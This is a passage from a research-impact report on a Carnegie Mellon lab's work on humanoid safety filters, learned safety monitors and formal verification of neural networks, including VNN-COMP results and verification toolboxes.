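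- Its right hand traced a circle while its waist and arms shifted to avoid people.
- An operator steered it towards an object on a table just as someone else reached for it, and the filter overrode the operator.

These trials show that the filter runs on a real humanoid and reacts correctly. Sun and colleagues did not report collision rates or the number of attempts for them, so they provide little evidence of its reliability.

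### Learned monitors

A humanoid robot has to avoid falling as well as keep its distance, so it can't simply freeze in mid-stride. Whether it can still recover depends on the controller that takes over. That is very hard to write as a formula, so the lab's recent work uses neural networks to estimate whether the robot can recover.

Agile But Safe, by Tairan He and colleagues, corrects the actions of a fast four-legged robot while it moves. A learned network estimates whether the robot is heading for a collision, and this estimate determines when the robot switches from its fast policy to a recovery policy. Carnegie Mellon University's *He, Tairan* page lists the paper as a finalist for a student award at a 2024 robotics conference.

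Two systems from 2026 apply similar ideas to humanoids, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Humanoid Robots* page. PRISM, led by Sun, learns to identify the states from which an emergency stop would still work. Borderline states are rare in ordinary data, so PRISM samples more of them.

λ-Reachability, led by Chen, learns the worst safety signal the robot will meet in the future under its current policy. A one-step version of the calculation takes the larger of today's danger and the predicted danger from tomorrow onwards:

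V(now) = max(danger now, V(next))

The setting λ controls how far ahead each update looks. In hardware tests of balance and obstacle avoidance, the network marked a point of no return before the robot fell or collided. The researchers proved that, with a small allowance for the episode ending, repeated exact updates converge to a single answer. This doesn't prove that a trained network has found that answer, so trust in its warnings depends on testing. Hu and others in the lab have worked on verifying neural barrier functions, one kind of learned safety function.

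A 2026 study by Yifan Sun, Liu and seven others, listed on Carnegie Mellon University's *Sun, Yifan* page, found humanoid safety filters inadequate.

### Use outside the lab

Control barrier functions have spread much further than safety indices. The citations in the lab's 2024 paper by Chen and colleagues give a rough measure of the gap. They discussed nine papers on uncertain or changing robots, all of which used barrier functions and none of which came from the lab. Of the six papers they cited on synthesis, Liu co-authored five, and the sixth was about barrier functions. A lab's citations probably overstate its share of the field, so the real gap is probably wider.

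The lab also uses barrier functions, the rival method. SPARK includes them, and Simin Liu's 2022 paper on limited motor commands was about neural barrier functions. The two approaches are so similar that an outside group could use barrier functions to solve the same problem without drawing on the lab's work.

SPARK's code is public, but as of late 2026 no outside group was confirmed to have run it. The lab itself carried out the trials on Unitree's G1, so they don't count as adoption by Unitree.

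The industrial links consist mostly of support. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that Siemens and Ford helped pay for the work on jerk limits and that FANUC donated the arm. The lab showed its interactive industrial robots to President Biden in January 2022, and that December it showed Ford a robot assembling parts with a person. None of the three companies is known to use a safety index from the lab on a production line.

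## Proving what a neural network will do

A learned danger estimate can be wrong, and testing finds its errors only at the inputs someone tries. For a network with six inputs, trying every combination of just ten values per input takes a million tests, and the network could still fail between the tested values. A proof also rules out failures at untested inputs, including rare ones no tester would think of.

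Verifying a network f means showing that

if x is in X, then f(x) is in Y

where X is a set of inputs and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. For a robot arm, X could be every combination of joint angles and speeds the arm can reach, and Y the motor commands within its limits.

### Bounds and splitting

A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show how such proofs work:

y = relu(x) − relu(x − 0.5), for x from 0 to 1

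The function relu leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The claim to prove is that y is never negative.

Bound propagation carries a range of possible values through the network, one layer at a time:

| x | relu(x) | relu(x − 0.5) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 |

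The first row doesn't prove the claim, because its lower bound is −0.5. To reach that value, x would have to be 0 in one neuron and 1 in the other. Simple intervals don't account for both neurons receiving the same x. Splitting the inputs at 0.5 gives a lower bound of 0 on both halves, which proves the claim.

Bounds that depend on x can do the same without splitting. Between 0 and 1, relu(x) equals x, and relu(x − 0.5) is at most 0.5x. So y is at least x − 0.5x = 0.5x, which is never negative. Many of the fastest verifiers use linear bounds like these and split only where the bounds are too loose, a procedure called branch and bound.

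The splitting makes verification slow. Each ReLU neuron that could be either on or off may double the number of cases, so 30 such neurons can produce about a billion. Some methods therefore stop early and return "unknown". They are still sound, meaning they report a proof only if the property holds. A complete method always reaches the right verdict, but it may take far too long.

### From a Stanford survey to the lab's toolbox

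Liu's work on verification began with colleagues at Stanford. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) put the existing methods into one mathematical framework and compared them on the same problems. Five of the six authors were at Stanford, and none of the lab's ten graduates was an author. The team also released NeuralVerification.jl, which implements the methods in the programming language Julia. It is slow because they wrote it mainly to teach how the methods work.

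The survey left out networks in a closed loop, where each output moves the robot, which changes the next input. This omission matters for robotics because a proof that each command is within limits does not show that the robot stays safe over time.

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, started in 2020 as a friendly event at which teams ran their own tools and reported the results. Liu was one of its early organisers. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) describes a stricter contest, in which the organisers introduced standard file formats and ran all the tools themselves on cloud computers of equal cost.

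Tianhao Wei, Liu and Cheng Tan of Northeastern University entered an adapted version of NeuralVerification.jl. It came tenth of 13 entries, with 48.1 points against 779.7 for the winner, α,β-CROWN. Part of the gap arose because it competed in only two of the eight scored benchmarks, which capped its score at 200 points. The winning team also included two Carnegie Mellon researchers, Huan Zhang and Zico Kolter, so Liu does not account for all of the university's success in this field.

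Wei, Marzari and colleagues (2024), in *ModelVerification.jl*, presented a faster and much broader successor, which they published at the Conference on Computer Aided Verification in 2025. The old toolbox handled plain feedforward networks, mostly with relu neurons. The new one adds:

- convolutional networks, which process images
- residual networks, in which some connections skip layers
- neural ordinary differential equations, which model continuous change
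- support for graphics processors
- searches for counterexamples, and maps of all the unsafe regions in a set of inputs.

It also introduces a kind of input set that contains every blend of several given images. For example, a user can check every mixture of a clear photograph and a foggy one.

The toolbox uses branch and bound. Users choose separately how it picks the next piece of the problem, how it splits that piece and how it computes bounds, so they can combine ideas from different verifiers. Many of these ideas came from outside the lab, and the available methods include a version of α,β-CROWN.

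In one experiment, Wei and colleagues checked whether two image classifiers would keep their answers when a black square covered part of the picture. The toolbox gave a definite result for all 100 images, proving 54 safe for the smaller network and 72 for the larger. The larger network had about 10% more parameters (its adjustable numbers), but it also had more layers, and checking it took nearly 12 times as long, 1,086 seconds against 94. The researchers gave no times for other tools on this task.

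Wei and colleagues compared tools on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. On one property, ModelVerification.jl took 3.34 seconds on average, compared with 8.37 for α,β-CROWN, 9.12 for PyRAT and 13.60 for Marabou. This shows that the new toolbox is fast on small networks, but not that it is the best verifier overall, because the times cover only one of ACAS Xu's ten properties and the team took the other tools' times from the competition instead of rerunning the tools. They planned a fuller comparison and better use of graphics processors.

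### Applications by the students

The first application was in databases. A learned index is a network that predicts where a record is stored. The prediction can be wildly wrong for a key that is not in the database, so the property to prove is a limit on the error for every possible key. Tan, Zhu and Guo, working at the technology company ByteDance without anyone from the lab, introduced a framework for this called Ouroboros in *Building Verified Neural Networks with Specifications for Systems*. Wei and Liu joined Tan for a later version, which Tan, Liu and colleagues (2023) described in *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros*. It alternates between training and verification to build a network that meets the user's specification.

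The same collaboration produced test problems for other people's verifiers. *NN4SysBench* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2024) collects networks from databases and other computer systems. The version in the 2026 competition has 11 networks. Two are learned indexes, four estimate how many records a database query will return, and five choose the quality of streamed video. Some of the properties to be verified limit the error, while others require a larger input to give a larger output.

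Wei also worked on training networks that are easier to verify. In the small example, relu(x) is stable because it is on for the whole range, while relu(x − 0.5) switches on halfway, which makes verification harder. Certified training makes a network easier to prove safe, but it often restricts the network so much that performance suffers. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Enhancing and Verifying the Robustness of Learning-based Systems* page, Wei's 2024 method uses the signal-to-noise ratio, a concept from engineering. It adds a term to the training objective that makes neurons vary less and stay stable more often.

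Results from another group show how much room there is for improvement. A classifier that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained for certification labelled 83.5% of ordinary test images correctly, but a verifier could prove for only 66.0% of the images that changing each pixel by up to 2/255 of its range would not alter the correct answer.

Closer to the lab's work on robots, Hanjiang Hu studied how to verify neural control barrier functions. Bounds on the function's value are not enough here, because safety depends on how the value changes as the robot moves:

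rate of change = slope of the function × velocity of the robot

*Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore combined bounds on the network's slope with linear bounds on the robot's motion. Corners in relu networks complicate this. The small network above has a slope of 1 before x = 0.5 and 0 after it, but no slope at 0.5. Treating a corner as a simple jump in slope makes the calculation possible, but a rigorous proof that the robot never leaves the safe set needs more care at those points.

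In *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to judge which states are safe and used failed proofs to guide further training. They obtained verified networks for all nine control tasks, each with a state described by two to six numbers. Each proof covers the whole bounded state space and includes the robot's motion, which makes it much more useful for safety than a proof about small changes to one image. However, Yang and colleagues wrote that real-world use would also require accounting for errors in learned models of the robot.

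The lab's project with Boeing, listed for 2023–2024, applied verification to computer vision. A network finds keypoints on an object in a camera image, and a program uses them to calculate the object's pose (its position and orientation). The team, which included Wei and Simin Liu, set out to certify that the calculated pose stays within an acceptable range when the image changes slightly. Their paper appeared in 2025, and Xusheng Luo and Changliu Liu followed it in 2026 with a method that verifies the keypoints jointly. The project page describes the 2025 paper as the first certification of a large-scale, real-world problem of this kind, but gives no success rates.

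### How far proofs scale

Verification is useful for robots only if it can handle the networks they run. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%). A problem counts as solved if the tool proves the property or finds a real counterexample. None of the 13 tools came from Liu's lab.

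The 94% is flattering, since almost a third of the problems involve tiny text classifiers, and α,β-CROWN solved all of those. Without them its share is 91%. The results also vary a lot between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| cersyve | Judging whether a controlled system is safe | 1,000–4,000 | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | Advising aircraft how to turn | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
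| ViT | Recognising images with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | Recognising images | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| NN4Sys | Running databases and video streaming | 33,000–37 million | 194 of 194 |
| VGGNet16 | Recognising images | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

Transformers, the design behind language models and many recent robot policies, are hard to verify even when very small, so size alone does not decide whether a proof succeeds. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. That score is difficult to trust because the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. The organisers also marked ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks as incorrect.

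A successful proof may cover only a narrow range of conditions. MetaRoom, a benchmark that Hu developed with Carnegie Mellon colleagues other than Liu, concerns object recognition from a moving camera. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of its 100 problems, but the camera movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 of a degree. A walking robot's camera moves much more than that with every step.

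The lab's cersyve benchmark, from work by Yang and colleagues, covers the full range of states but only for simple systems. A humanoid with 29 joints, like the one in the SPARK trials, has 58 joint angles and speeds, not counting its position or surroundings. Splitting each number's range in half gives 64 pieces to check for six numbers and about 300 quadrillion for 58. Good bounds make most of those splits unnecessary, but nobody in the competition has verified anything close to a humanoid in a closed loop.

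For now, verification suits small learned safety functions on simple robots. It could also check limited properties of larger networks, such as whether a command stays within bounds for a narrow set of inputs. It cannot yet replace testing for a humanoid's whole control system.

### Uptake of the survey, competition and software

The survey is still cited, for example by Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, seven years after it first appeared. A citation is the weakest form of uptake, and the credit for it belongs to Liu and her Stanford co-authors.

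The competition has had a deeper effect, since research groups adapt their tools to its formats and test them on its problems. Liu deserves part of the credit for its early years, and she co-wrote its reports up to 2023. She was not an author of the 2024 report, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak et al., 2024), or of the next two. The competition has continued without her, with eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and 11 in 2026.

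The students' clearest influence is through benchmarks. The team behind the lab's 2021 competition entry proposed the NN4Sys benchmark that year, and the competition still used it in 2026. By then the α,β-CROWN team and researchers at Northeastern were submitting it jointly. The 2026 competition also included Cersyve, which Hu, Wei and Liu proposed with two colleagues. Both were in the main track, where a benchmark needs votes from at least half of the participants, so outside groups chose these problems and ran their own verifiers on them. This reuse falls in the third grade of uptake. NN4Sys is a slightly weaker case, because two members of the original α,β-CROWN team, Huan Zhang and Kaidi Xu, had co-written the NN4SysBench paper with Wei and Liu.

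There is much less evidence of the software's influence. The lab reused Stanford's code when it adapted NeuralVerification.jl, but Liu had helped create the original. No confirmed outside project builds on either toolbox. ModelVerification.jl was meant to help beginners learn, but that does not show that anyone teaches with it. ModelVerification.jl also faces strong competition. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding assistant, took second place in 2026. It solved 3,108 problems, only 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN.

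Other groups are working on Hu's problem. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) extends linear bounds to a network's slopes and verifies larger networks than leading methods based on logical solvers. In *Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues argue that existing linear bounds are too loose to scale well, and propose tighter ones for networks with smooth neurons. This work shows that Hu chose a problem others consider important, but it is not evidence that they use Hu's method.
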